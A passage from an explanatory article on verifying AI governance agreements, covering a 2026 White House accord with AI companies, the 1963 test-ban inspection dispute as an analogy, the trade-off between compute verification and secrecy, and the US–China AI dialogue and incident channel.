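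The White House accord of September 29 covers more companies but produces weaker evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. An auditor's report would give an opinion on whether a company's controls work, but a company with working controls could still understate its training compute.

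The companies later met officials on December 3 and agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

### Three inspections or seven

States face a harder version of the same problem. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have needed to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed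 later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required site visits.

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website about defense and foreign policy, treats this dispute as a warning for agreements on AI. Its author argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations, because every visit gave reassurance but was also an opportunity to spy.

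The same choice would arise with the power probes in the earlier example of 40,000 H100s. Thirty probes had about a 95% chance of covering at least one chip in a hidden run, while ten would have only about a 63% chance. But about 27 of the 30 probes would be on chips doing permitted work, which might include military projects. Both sides would know the odds, but they would still have to judge whether the extra certainty is worth the extra exposure.

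The article considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed within its declared limits, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The monitor could also learn from this information how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its training.

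This problem is worse when inspectors can't easily separate forbidden activity from legitimate activity. Missile silos are large, fixed and used for one purpose, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may see valuable commercial processes. AI clusters are in between, because they are as visible as silos but the same chips can do commercial, scientific and military work.

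The author mainly argues that solving one of these problems can make another worse. If a state limits what inspectors see, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more inspections. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find violations, but also help them extract secrets from harmless records, including ones they collected years earlier.

### Can better tools ease the conflict?

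Heim and colleagues are more optimistic. They think most of the information providers need isn't confidential, and that confidential computing may eventually protect the rest. FlexHEGs apply the same idea to rival states. They could sign a claim about a run's size without revealing the exact total. If such tools worked, a state could provide more assurance without revealing additional sensitive information.

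The War on the Rocks article recognizes this possibility and makes it a condition for a good agreement. Inspected parties should be able to confirm what a monitor collected, kept and passed on. But the article treats it as a conjecture that this could work for AI computing against a hostile state.

Even perfect proofs can reveal something if the verifier receives enough of them. If a state has to prove every week whether any run above the threshold is in progress, the yes-or-no answers together show when every large run started and ended. A report every three months would hide those dates, but a 90-day run could then begin and finish before the other side heard about it. The two states would have to decide how much warning they wanted and how much of their schedules to reveal, much as the negotiators of 1963 had to settle on a number of visits.

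The optimistic view has better support within one country, where a regulator can rely on billing records and coarse telemetry that reveal little. The skeptical view is stronger for now between rival states, because nobody has built flexHEGs and the cryptographic proofs require far too much computation for frontier training.

Neither view matters much if one state doesn't want an agreement. The author notes that a country expecting a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival about large training runs. Better tools could make an agreement easier to check, but they couldn't give that country a reason to sign one.

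### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are talking about AI, but published accounts of the talks don't mention verification. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The announcement didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

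US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in November. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. He had said earlier the talks could also cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Countries can discuss all these subjects without letting anyone inspect a data center.

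Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement would be very hard to verify with evidence about computing, because a chip's activity doesn't show whether an officer approved an attack.

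The incident channel's only evidence would be each government's own reports. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that both countries would need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

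The American rule on rented chips shows how evidence that only one side wants can hurt cooperation. The suppliers' checks on who owns each customer may help the United States enforce its export controls, but they give China no information. The Commerce Department announced the rule days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

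An incident channel could still give the two governments practice in exchanging sensitive information. They would have to decide what to disclose, how quickly and to whom, and any agreement on training runs would raise the same questions. In November, Bessent was still saying that the two countries were establishing the channel.
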